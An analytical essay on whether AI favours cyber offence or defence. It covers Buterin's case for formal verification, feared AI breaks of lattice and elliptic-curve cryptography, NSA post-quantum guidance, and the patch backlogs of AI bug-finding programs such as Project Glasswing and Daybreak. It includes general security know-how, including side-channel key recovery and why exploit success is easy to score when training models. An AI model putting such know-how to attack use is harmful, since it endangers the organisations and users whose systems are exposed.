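Buterin's essay openly acknowledges the weaknesses of his preferred method. The hardest to fix is that people prove the wrong thing, or too little. The bank's theorem covers only the total, so a program that let anyone take Alice's money would satisfy it. The bank could add a second theorem, that only the owner of an account may send from it. A thief could still "send" Alice −20 from his own account. The program would subtract −20 from his balance, which adds 20, and take 20 from hers. Both theorems would still hold, because the total hasn't changed and the thief sent from his own account. The bank needs a third theorem to prevent this, and nobody can prove that three are enough.

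The code around the proof can fail too. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography developer, found that a partly verified library from the company Cryspen produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different computers. The library implemented ML-DSA, one of the new signature standards that governments want people to adopt. On some processors, it passed wrong numbers to a basic operation in a section whose proof was unfinished. Another Cryspen library crashed when it received a malformed message.

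A 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler, is more encouraging. Researchers found errors in CompCert because its model of one type of processor left out a limit on the size of a number. Using the same tests, they found errors throughout other well-known compilers, including in the middle stages, where they found none in CompCert. The proof worked for the parts of CompCert it covered, and the errors were at the edges of that coverage.

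Hardware is harder still, because a computer's power use varies slightly with the data it handles. Someone nearby with the right equipment can recover a secret key by recording that power use over many encryptions. Researchers try to prove that a circuit resists this attack by assuming that the attacker can observe only a limited number of points in it. But real circuits also leak when a value changes, which can reveal the old and new values together, so an attacker may learn more than the assumption allows.

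Buterin's remedy is for a programmer to state what she wants in several ways, as tests, as a readable program and as a list of properties from ten friends, and have a machine check that they all agree. This should catch many omissions, but all ten friends may forget the same thing. He admits that people could prove ten versions of the Ethereum virtual machine equivalent and then find that they share a fatal flaw, but he thinks this is much less likely than such a flaw in one of today's versions.

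In September 2026 Buterin went further than the essay. According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*, he now thought that it isn't enough for developers to verify only the parts they consider critical, and that AI makes it both possible and necessary to verify whole programs. The Cryspen bug supports this view, since the error was in a part without a finished proof. But verifying more code takes longer, and a longer transition gives attackers more time. He also conceded that a definition of "secure" can be more than a thousand lines long and still miss something.

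Buterin argued that if AI can prove Fermat's Last Theorem, it can prove that a complicated program is secure. He is probably right that finding proofs won't be the obstacle for long. But a security proof also needs a precise statement of what "secure" means, and nobody has one for a phone that is as short and widely agreed on as Fermat's Last Theorem.

### A forecast about the price of Bitcoin

Liron Shapira, an investor who hosts a podcast about the dangers of AI, took the opposite view. On September 6, 2026, he forecast with 50% confidence that Bitcoin would lose at least half its price within two years "because of AI undermining what people imagined were its security or robustness guarantees". Crowdfund Insider noted that Bitcoin was trading near $80,000, so the forecast implied a price of about $40,000 or less. BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin-Crash durch KI?* pointed out that he didn't say which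 part of the system AI would undermine.

Buterin disagreed the next day. He was optimistic about cybersecurity in the long run, saw the transition as the main problem, and expected Bitcoin to handle well any issue that doesn't require "social consensus", meaning community-wide agreement to change the rules. He called the chance that AI would break Bitcoin's hash functions or its proof-of-work system "tiny". He wrote that he would have offered a bet, but that with about 90% of his net worth in crypto he was basically already taking it. Later that month he called cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring once people get their shit together".

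Buterin's ether holdings show that he is sincere, but they are poor evidence that he is right, because he has owned ether since he helped create Ethereum and many things besides security affect its price. A bet with Shapira would have been slightly better evidence, but they would still have needed someone to decide why the price had moved.

The price itself is a poor test of whether defenders are winning. Bitcoin lost more than three quarters of its value between November 2021 and November 2022, as interest rates rose and large crypto firms collapsed, and nobody had broken its cryptography. Events in 2026 show how loosely prices follow security:

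- In June a researcher who worked with Zcash, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy, used Claude to find a critical flaw that experts had missed for more than four years. Pan (2026), in *Crypto Token's 50% Wipeout Shows Magnitude of AI-Hacking Threat*, reported that the token fell by about half after Zcash disclosed it. A defender had found the flaw, which is what Buterin hopes AI will make possible.
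- In September hackers took bitcoin worth $320 million from the Liquid Network, a separate network for trading it. Bitcoin's price was down 0.6% when wallstreet:online's *Droht Bitcoin wegen KI ein 50-%-Crash?* reported the theft.
- In late November Bitcoin slid on a rumor about new cryptography papers from Anthropic, which turned out to pose no practical threat to anyone.

Investors' reaction to Zcash may have been reasonable. Buterin had warned in May that when someone exploits a flaw in a system built on zero-knowledge proofs, nobody may be able to tell what happened or when, so investors had to account for thefts that might already have taken place. Shapira's forecast is partly about what people believe, so even a panic over a harmless rumor might support it. Such a panic would not show whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

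### The October warning

Buterin's word "tiny" applied to hash functions and proof of work. Bitcoin and Ethereum also use elliptic-curve signatures, which owners need to authorize payments. Changing the signature system requires the community-wide agreement he had set aside. He warned about these signatures a month after the exchange with Shapira.

Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, had called on the industry to plan for a "bunker mode". OpenAI had just published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from an internal model, and Drake thought AI might break elliptic-curve signatures before quantum computers do, in the worst case within months. The Block's *Don't rush anything* (2026) reports that Buterin took the risk seriously but told people not to rush to move their money into new wallets, because he had lost more money to botched transfers than to hackers. He still recommended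 moving to addresses that have never signed a payment, if doing so is easy. The public key for such an address stays hidden, and an attacker needs it to work out the private key.

Buterin worried more about lattice cryptography, the planned replacement for elliptic curves. Engineers have mostly assumed that quantum computers will break elliptic curves but leave hash functions and lattices safe. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given spot. Buterin saw a "good chance" that two years of AI mathematics would seriously weaken lattices.

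He drew the comparison from the history of RSA, an older system that depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Trying every possible factor of a 64-byte number would take up to about 2²⁵⁶ divisions, which no computer will ever do. But mathematicians found far better methods, the best of which is the number field sieve, and a team factored a number of that size in 1999. RSA keys now need nearly 400 bytes. According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Could Weaken Crypto Security in 2 Years*, Buterin asked whether elliptic curves and lattices might have similar shortcuts that people "are simply not smart enough to discover". He thought it very plausible that AI would find one if it delivered 50 years of mathematics in two.

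This is an argument from analogy, and it depends heavily on the "if." Mathematicians have studied elliptic-curve cryptography since 1985 without finding a general shortcut for breaking it on ordinary computers. That is good evidence that people won't easily find one, but much weaker evidence that AI won't.

Buterin prefers hash functions because they have no neat mathematical structure to exploit, and signature schemes such as SPHINCS need nothing else. Ethereum's plans rely on them. Encryption between strangers is harder, because mathematicians have shown that no standard method can build it from hashes alone. If elliptic curves and lattices were both broken, people could still sign payments but would lose the main ways of setting up a private conversation online.

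### Why a correct program can't rescue a weak cipher

Julius Caesar is said to have encrypted messages by shifting each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A programmer could write this cipher in Lean and prove that the program shifts every letter correctly and that decrypting always recovers the message. Anyone could still read the messages by trying all 25 shifts, because the proof shows only that the program implements the cipher correctly, and the cipher itself is weak.

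Proofs of security, as opposed to correctness, include the cipher's strength as an assumption. Buterin's essay presents a theorem about X3DH, a method that the messaging app Signal developed for agreeing on a secret key. It has roughly this form:

advantage(eavesdropper against X3DH) ≤ advantage(best related attack on DDH)

An advantage measures how much better than guessing an attacker does. The left side of the inequality is the eavesdropper's advantage in telling the secret key from random noise. The right side is the advantage in solving the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem (DDH), which in Signal's case concerns elliptic curves. If nobody can solve DDH, the right side is close to zero, so the left side is too and the eavesdropper learns nothing useful. If an AI finds a way to solve DDH, the right side may be close to one, and the theorem, though still true, no longer protects anybody.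 The theorem Buterin wants for STARKs, which let a computer prove that it ran a program correctly, would likewise offer protection only if nobody has broken the hash function.

Buterin's essay took the cryptographic assumptions as given, but the October warning is about whether those assumptions hold. Formal verification can still help, because changing ciphers means replacing old, heavily tested code with new code. Cryspen's bug was in one of those replacements.

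### What the agencies and companies announced

Many people conflated two announcements about AI and cryptography from late 2026. On November 30, Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattices. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

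| | Anthropic's papers | Discoveries behind the NSA's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | AI companies the government hasn't named |
| Role of AI | Anthropic credits an unreleased Claude model | The agencies haven't explained it |
| What they affect | The mathematics behind the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA | "Some" cryptography now in use |
| Practical danger | None at the key sizes people use | No "immediate and widespread threat" |

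Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026) quotes the verdict of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of leading cryptographers, that "the scale of the new attack is galactic". Cryptographers call a method galactic when it is faster only at impractically large sizes. If an old method takes n³ steps and a new one takes 10¹⁰⁰ × n², the new one is faster only when n exceeds 10¹⁰⁰. Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that Anthropic was somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said that Anthropic had found no better attack on the adopted standards, and that lattice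 designs without special structure now looked more secure.

Eight weeks after Buterin predicted trouble for lattices, an AI model made a theoretical advance against them, according to its maker. The advance is in the direction he warned about but falls far short of the "serious hits" he had in mind.

Much less is public about the other discoveries. The NSA attributed them to "Frontier SI companies" (SI stands for "Super Intelligence") and named no company, algorithm or method. In a joint statement that day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said that the companies' discoveries "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use", but that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it. They also praised AI models' mathematical abilities, which suggests that models made or helped with the discoveries,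 but they haven't described any model's part or said that anyone has broken encryption in use. A US official told the Wall Street Journal, in a story that Hindustan Times ran as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, that the warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's. Valsorda, who found the Cryspen bug, told the Journal that such a statement from the NSA "is not business as usual".

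The NSA had also announced post-quantum measures on October 1, according to its *News & Highlights* (2026), but at that time it mentioned only quantum computers. In December it added the AI companies' discoveries as a second reason. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others backed the change in a joint statement quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, and said they were helping organizations and governments carry it out.

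### Moving quickly onto uncertain ground

The main reason to replace older encryption quickly is that adversaries can record encrypted messages and wait for a way to read them. Patching a flaw in a program closes its exposure window, but no later upgrade protects messages that have already been recorded. The NSA says that adversaries are already recording messages. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to switch their key exchange by the end of 2030 and their signatures by the end of 2031. If an agency uses the old method in 2029 to send a message that has to stay secret for 15 years, that method must remain unbroken until 2044.

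The government's chosen replacements are mostly lattice-based algorithms, which Buterin distrusts. The approved algorithms listed in Stern's (2026) slides for a security conference are ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, ML-DSA for general signatures, and hash-based signatures for software and firmware. The two positions are still fairly close, since the NSA requires the largest version of each lattice standard and Buterin also recommended larger sizes. The NSA allows the more conservative hash-based method for firmware because firmware signatures are among the hardest things to replace once a device is in use.

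Doubts about lattices do not justify staying with RSA and elliptic curves. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego pointed out that a company that stopped its migration would keep older methods that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommended combining several systems. If a message is protected by both an elliptic curve and a lattice, an attacker who finds a shortcut against one still has to break the other.

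Adoption of post-quantum encryption is further along than the alarm suggests. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported that 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already used it, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. This is an excellent result for defense, and Cloudflare and the browser makers achieved it without requiring most users to do anything. However, the figure covers only the connection to Cloudflare. Old equipment and firmware will take much longer, and some of it may need new hardware, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

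The episode is also awkward for d/acc because Buterin wanted users to be able to check their own security, and they can't check whether their messages are at risk. Companies found the weaknesses and told the government before anyone is known to have used them, which is what a defender would want. But a few companies and agencies now know which encryption is weaker than people thought, and everyone else has to trust what they say.

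### What would show that he is right or wrong

Buterin's claim about software would look right if attackers with the best AI tools kept failing against verified cores that protect a lot of money, and the few successful break-ins came through unverified code. It would look wrong if they kept getting in by violating properties that developers forgot to state, which AI can also search for. Security firms could collect this evidence by publishing, after each theft, whether the breached system had a proof and whether the attack fell within the proof's scope.

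For the wider claim that cybersecurity favors defense to hold, total losses must fall as a share of the money at stake. Buterin could be right about proofs but wrong about cybersecurity if verified contracts became common and thieves stole more keys and passwords instead. He gave no date for the end of the transition, so he can explain any year of heavy losses as part of it.

His warning about lattices does have a date, October 2028. It will have been right if an attack found by AI forces cryptographers to raise the recommended key sizes sharply by then. An attack that broke today's key sizes on ordinary computers would be much worse, because private communication has no good substitute ready. If the key sizes haven't changed by then, Buterin was too pessimistic in October, and the assumptions behind the proofs he praised in May are safer than he feared. The answer may come sooner if the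 companies publish the discoveries that the NSA wouldn't describe.

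## AI bug-finding programs and the patching delay

Buterin expects defenders to come out ahead once the transition period ends. Published counts from three programs that use AI to find and fix software flaws help show how far along that transition is. The programs are the AI Cyber Challenge (a contest that the US defense research agency DARPA held from 2023 to 2025), Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's Daybreak. All three organizations have counted the flaws they found much more carefully than the fixes people installed.

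### A contest with planted flaws

DARPA held a contest for software that could find and repair flaws without human help. According to *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the contest, it was the largest yet for such systems. For the final, the organizers planted known flaws in real open-source programs containing 54 million lines of code. The seven finalists' systems had to find the flaws, prove they were real and write patches.

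DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43, or 68%. At the semifinal a year earlier, the shares were 37% and 25%. The 68% is a share of all the planted flaws, although the article describes it as a share of the flaws that teams identified. The teams patched about 80% of the 54 flaws they found. A defender who ran only one of the systems would probably have done worse.

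The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but a task could be as small as assessing a bug report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of $359,000 for computing and AI models. That is about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws the teams patched (43 planted and 11 real), though some of the money was spent on several teams fixing the same flaw.

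The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. All 11 patches for these flaws were for Java programs. Nobody knows how many such flaws the 54 million lines contain, so the share that the teams found is unknown.

The contest measured capability. A team scored when its patch worked, without having to persuade a busy volunteer to accept the patch or a hospital to install it. The contest did well by Buterin's second standard, spreading power, because all seven teams agreed to publish their systems as open source. A small organization can run one of these systems without asking permission, although it still has to pay for a capable AI model.

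### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release to the public. The company instead gave early access to about 50 organizations, mostly ones whose software many others depend on. Anthropic said at the launch that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

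Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 22, 2026 reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The update describes one crime that the newer model helped prevent, a fraudulent bank transfer of $1.5 million.

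Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its record there is easier to check. The model lists candidate flaws, and outside security firms reproduce some of them, discard the false ones, and write reports for each project's maintainers. Other reports go to maintainers without that check, sometimes at their request. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, and Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures for reports and patches to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

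| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

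The true backlog is probably smaller. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may not notice. Nearly two thirds of the reports went out without an outside check, so some are false alarms that need no patch. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic includes in that figure real bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer will never fix.

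By May, Anthropic had conceded that progress now depended mainly on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than on how fast they could find them, as before. Fixing a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic also warned of a dangerous "interim period" in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. An AI company benefits from saying that its model finds more flaws than people can fix, but slow patching also means that the program had so far protected far fewer people than the headline number suggests.

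In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic partly answers the last objection by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint of the details, for each finding. When it later reveals the details, anyone can check that they match. This proves that Anthropic hasn't changed the finding since it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

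In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, tried to check the program's record after nearly five months. The dashboard claimed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger listed 202. Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional batches, which may explain part of the gap. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainers' lower ratings are the most important correction to the headline figures, because maintainers know best how people use their software. At least 18 flaws already had a patch before Anthropic reported them.

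### Daybreak

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), a June 22 post on the program of the same name, also states that reports alone "do not protect anyone" and that patching is now the bottleneck. Through Patch the Planet, the part of the program for open-source software, OpenAI pays security engineers, initially from the firm Trail of Bits, to check what its models find, write the patches, and take them to maintainers.

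Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 37 merged patches after work on 19 projects, though some of them added tests and scanning tools instead of closing a hole. OpenAI's *Daybreak* now lists 65 projects, 1,885 issues, 661 patches written and 458 accepted. Maintainers accepted about 69% of the patches, and about 24% of the issues have an accepted patch, twice Anthropic's 12%. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI counts issues that still need checking and Anthropic counts reports it has sent. Still, it makes sense that a maintainer would deal faster with a tested patch than with a description of a problem. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits called the reports better than any others the project had received that year, but the firm picked the quotations, so they don't show how a typical maintainer felt.

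OpenAI also sells a scanning tool, Codex Security. By June, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and the company counted another 500,000 that software had judged to be fixed. Both numbers are far higher than 458, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked them, and the company doesn't break them down by severity. Anthropic reported that more than 2,100 flaws were patched in three weeks with its tool for business customers. It explained that companies fix their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The delay thus depends heavily on whether anyone is paid to fix the flaws.

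### How long a flaw stays dangerous

Neither company's patch count measures whether anyone installed the patches. The exposure window, when a flaw endangers a computer, runs from the day an attacker can exploit the flaw until the day the computer's owner installs the fix.

Suppose a defender finds a flaw on day 0, an attacker has a working exploit on day E, and the developer releases a fix on day F. At the end of each week after that, a share u of the computers that still have the flaw install the fix. If u is 25%, then 75% of computers are still vulnerable after one week, 56% after two and 32% after four. The average computer waits 7/u days for its update, which is 28 days here. If the exploit exists by the time the fix comes out, the average exposure is

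exposure = (F − E) + 7/u

If the exploit arrives some whole number of weeks after the fix, many computers are already safe, and the average is

exposure = (7/u) × (1 − u)^((E − F)/7)

With a fix on day 14, the illustrative results are:

| Exploit ready | Average exposure per computer |
|---|---|
| Day 42, four weeks after the fix | 9 days |
| Day 14, the same day as the fix | 28 days |
| Day 7, a week before the fix | 35 days |

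In the worst case, releasing the fix a week sooner would save 7 days. Getting half of the remaining computers to update each week, instead of a quarter, would save 14 days.

The example's round numbers are close to real ones. A fix on day 14 matches the two weeks that Anthropic reported for serious flaws, and the update rate is close to data from the security company Qualys. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reported that 35% of known cases in 2025 were still open 28 days after the US government listed the flaw as one that attackers use, up from 27% in 2024. The example's 32% lies between the two. The formula underestimates the delay among the slowest owners because it assumes that everyone eventually updates, while Abbasi found that about 9% of cases stay open.

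Exploits often come before the fix. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reported that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated an average time to exploit of minus seven days in 2025. That was down from 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. VulnCheck found that, among flaws known to have been exploited, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reported. But the share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from about 29% to 23% (VulnCheck, 2026). The Mandiant and VulnCheck figures can both be right, because Mandiant gives a mean and VulnCheck a median, for different sets of flaws.

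Patching was getting slower even before AI began finding flaws in bulk. Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, which covers a period before that surge, found that organizations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32, and had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the government's list, down from 38% (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Abbasi argues that defenders didn't slacken, since the typical time to close a single case held at nine days while the number of cases grew 78% in a year, to 527 million. He concludes that only automated patching can close the gap. His employer, Qualys, sells tools for managing this work and would benefit from that conclusion, but this interest doesn't easily explain the growth in cases.

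### A hundred hidden flaws

Finding flaws faster can be worthwhile even if it raises risk for a while. For example, a widely used program might have 100 flaws that nobody knows about. Each year attackers find 10% of those that remain, and they use each one for 90 days before someone notices and the developer releases a fix. The average computer takes another 28 days to be updated, so each flaw exposes it for 118 days. In the first year attackers find 10 flaws, which adds up to 1,180 days of exposure, counting each flaw separately. In the second year they find nine more, which adds 1,062 days, and so on.

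Now suppose defenders use AI to find all 100 flaws in January and the developer fixes them at once. Attackers study each fix and have an exploit the same day. Each flaw then causes 28 days of exposure, for a total of 2,800 days. Exposure in the first year is more than twice what it would have been without the program, but no flaws are left after that. Without the program, total exposure would reach about 3,200 days by the end of the third year and 7,700 after ten.

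The short-run harm depends on how many fixes attackers turn into attacks. In this example, the first year is worse only if they turn more than 42 of the 100 fixes into attacks. So far they seem to do this far less often. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 1,061 flaws found with AI help, of which attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. Attackers had used one of the 126 published flaws from Glasswing. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that frontier AI has so far been more likely to help defenders than attackers.

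That count is good evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but most of these flaws became public only recently, and the typical exploited flaw takes months to show up in such records. The count also leaves out flaws that attackers find with their own AI, since they don't publish them. Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, but that was before Mythos Preview came out in 2026.

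The bigger danger is that attackers get similar models before maintainers fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. In the example, suppose this lets attackers find 50 of the 100 flaws in a year instead of 10. Without a defensive program, exposure in that year is 5,900 days. Finding the flaws reduces exposure very little unless maintainers also fix them. If defenders find all 100 but maintainers fix only 12 (the percentage on Anthropic's dashboard) before attackers start looking, exposure is still about 5,530 days, only 6% less. If maintainers fix all 100, it is at most 2,800 days.

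### Who gets the defenses first

Glasswing was open only to selected partners, which left out most people and organizations. Critics call the resulting problem the dual-use gap. As models improve, they help defenders who have them more, but they also do more harm to the people attackers target. The benefits don't offset the harm because the people harmed are often not the ones who benefit.

Suppose that each of 100 organizations has a 10% chance of a break-in each year. Better AI doubles the risk to 20% for everyone, and then the 60 large organizations get a defensive model that cuts theirs to 2%. The expected number of break-ins per year falls from the original 10 to about nine, but the 40 small organizations can now expect eight of them, up from four.

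Open-source maintainers have a similar problem. OpenAI cites research that in 94% of the widely used projects it covered, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code. Even a free model gives them more reports to read. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool cURL, received five findings from Mythos Preview, only one of which was a real vulnerability, according to Garrity. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the backlog has forced some bug bounty programs to close, including cURL's.

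Anthropic has answered that its partners aren't the only ones who benefit. When a company fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who uses that software can install the fix. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. A small shop with no access to the model benefits from the patch. This argument is strong for a browser that updates itself, but weak for a water utility that has to shut down equipment before it can install anything. The utility may also have old, custom-made software that no partner will ever scan.

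Anthropic also responded by extending the program in June to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care organizations. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools, so the roughly 200 organizations in the program made up at most 0.1% of them. It wouldn't release the model to everyone until it had safeguards to stop attackers from using it. That worry is reasonable, but until then a company decides which defenders can use the model.

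OpenAI wrote in June that defensive AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few". In September, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion of subsidized access over six months, starting with American water and power operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI had already approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces. A pilot will train a first group of public agencies and water systems through MS-ISAC, a center that shares security information among local governments. A week later, OpenAI offered every verified federal, state, local and tribal government access at half price.

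These are the right people to help. But The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* pointed out that the commitment is in credits, access and training, not cash, and that OpenAI announced it the day it launched a model it rates Critical for cyber capability. A utility with one overworked technician can use credits to find flaws, but the technician still needs time to fix them. The training may help with that, and Patch the Planet directly helps fix flaws in open-source software. The $1 billion is the amount committed, and OpenAI hasn't yet published how much of it utilities and towns have used.

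### Counts that would show protection

For open-source software, the most useful count would be the number of reported flaws that still lack a patch. Glasswing's backlog will shrink only when maintainers patch more flaws each week than Anthropic reports, and from May to November they patched less than a sixth as many as it reported. If the backlog fell while attackers kept using about 1% of the flaws, the pessimism here about patching would be wrong. Anthropic could make this count more useful by leaving out false alarms, duplicates and bugs that maintainers have decided not to fix.

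The next measure should be how many computers have the fix. Companies such as Qualys could track each flaw that AI found and publish the share of computers still unpatched after 28 days, separately for large firms and small organizations. If half of the remaining computers updated each week, that share would be about 6% instead of 35%. If only large firms improved, that would confirm the objection about the dual-use gap.

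The long-run benefit in the example comes from reaching zero flaws, so it also matters whether the supply of flaws is running out. It didn't seem to be in 2026, when a stronger model found ten times as many flaws in Firefox as its predecessor. Mozilla could scan the same code with each new model and publish how many more serious flaws each one finds. If that number falls toward zero over several generations of models, defenders will be close to the end of the transition. If it keeps rising, defenders will have to race attackers to patch new flaws each time a new model appears.

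Break-ins are the best measure, and MS-ISAC could count them in its pilot. Some water systems will get help months before others, so the center could compare how many in each group suffer a break-in in the meantime. It would have to choose the early group at random, because otherwise the best-run utilities might volunteer first and skew the comparison. Serious attacks on water systems are rare, so the center would probably have to count smaller intrusions too.

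## The case that offense has grown faster

In *The End-State Fallacy*, Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, agrees with much of Buterin's forecast. He thinks AI may one day audit every line of code and patch flaws before attackers can use them. But he argues that people who treat the next few years as if they were that end state miss the urgent problem, because AI is currently improving attack faster than it is improving defenders' capacity to respond.

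Suppose cybercrime costs a country $100 billion a year. AI doubles the cost for five years, and then defenders catch up and the cost settles at $50 billion. The country loses an extra $500 billion during the transition and saves $50 billion a year afterward, so it takes ten years to recover the loss. A correct prediction of the long-run cost would still have been a poor guide to the first five years. Later savings also can't make up for some losses, such as deaths from an attack on a hospital.

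Lahav proposes Differential Defensive Cyber Acceleration (DDCA), which means speeding up defensive uses of AI in computer security ahead of offensive ones, instead of waiting for general progress to bring the good end state. This is close to d/acc without the decentralization. Lahav is skeptical about how well defense is doing so far, but still thinks people should try to speed it up.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said in a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, that whoever uses AI on software first gets an advantage that is "significant but perishable". Whether offense or defense wins in the long run, fixes for flaws like those Glasswing found help most if people install them before criminals get a similar model.

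Irregular benefits if AI companies and governments believe that offense is ahead, because they then have more reason to pay for security testing. Irregular's summary of the essay gives no figures for the claim, so the evidence has to come from other sources.

### Why an exploit is easy to check

AI models now learn many skills by trying a task thousands of times while a program scores each attempt. In *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (2026), Fernando Montenegro of the Futurum Group, an analyst firm that advises technology companies, argues that offense might move first because attacks are easy to score this way and defenses aren't. An exploit either works or it doesn't, but confirming that a defense works requires considering every route an attacker might take, and then waiting to see whether it holds.

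Suppose a model breaks into a practice computer once in every 100 attempts. A script can easily detect a success, for instance by checking whether the model has copied a secret file. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%, and training can reinforce whatever worked. Now suppose a company tests a new defense and all 500 attacks fail. By a standard statistical rule, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.6% of such attacks would succeed. At a 0.6% success rate, an attacker who tries 1,000 times will almost certainly get in. The test also covers only the kinds of attack the testers thought to try.

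Montenegro concludes that the gap is structural, and that more capable models will widen it about as often as they narrow it. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, makes a similar argument about organizations in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (2026). Ellis describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated the software it depends on. An attacker's AI can try exploits on tens of thousands of targets without waiting for a committee to approve the change or a finance department to approve the budget. Both arguments imply that AI can replace people on offense but only helps them work faster on defense.

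The testing argument is strongest for detection. When a security team sees an employee log in at 3 a.m., no script can determine whether it is really the employee, so a model's guess can't be scored quickly and reliably. The argument is much weaker for repairs, because a defender who has a working exploit can patch the program and run the exploit again, which is as easy as the attacker's test. The teams in DARPA's contest relied on such tests.

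Montenegro thinks that easy-to-run tests for defense would need a different kind of AI, perhaps one that combines learning with formal reasoning. But formal verification already provides such a test for properties that a programmer can state precisely.

Attackers also risk more when they test outside a practice range, because a failed attempt against a real bank may alert the bank. Partial progress in a long intrusion is also difficult to score.

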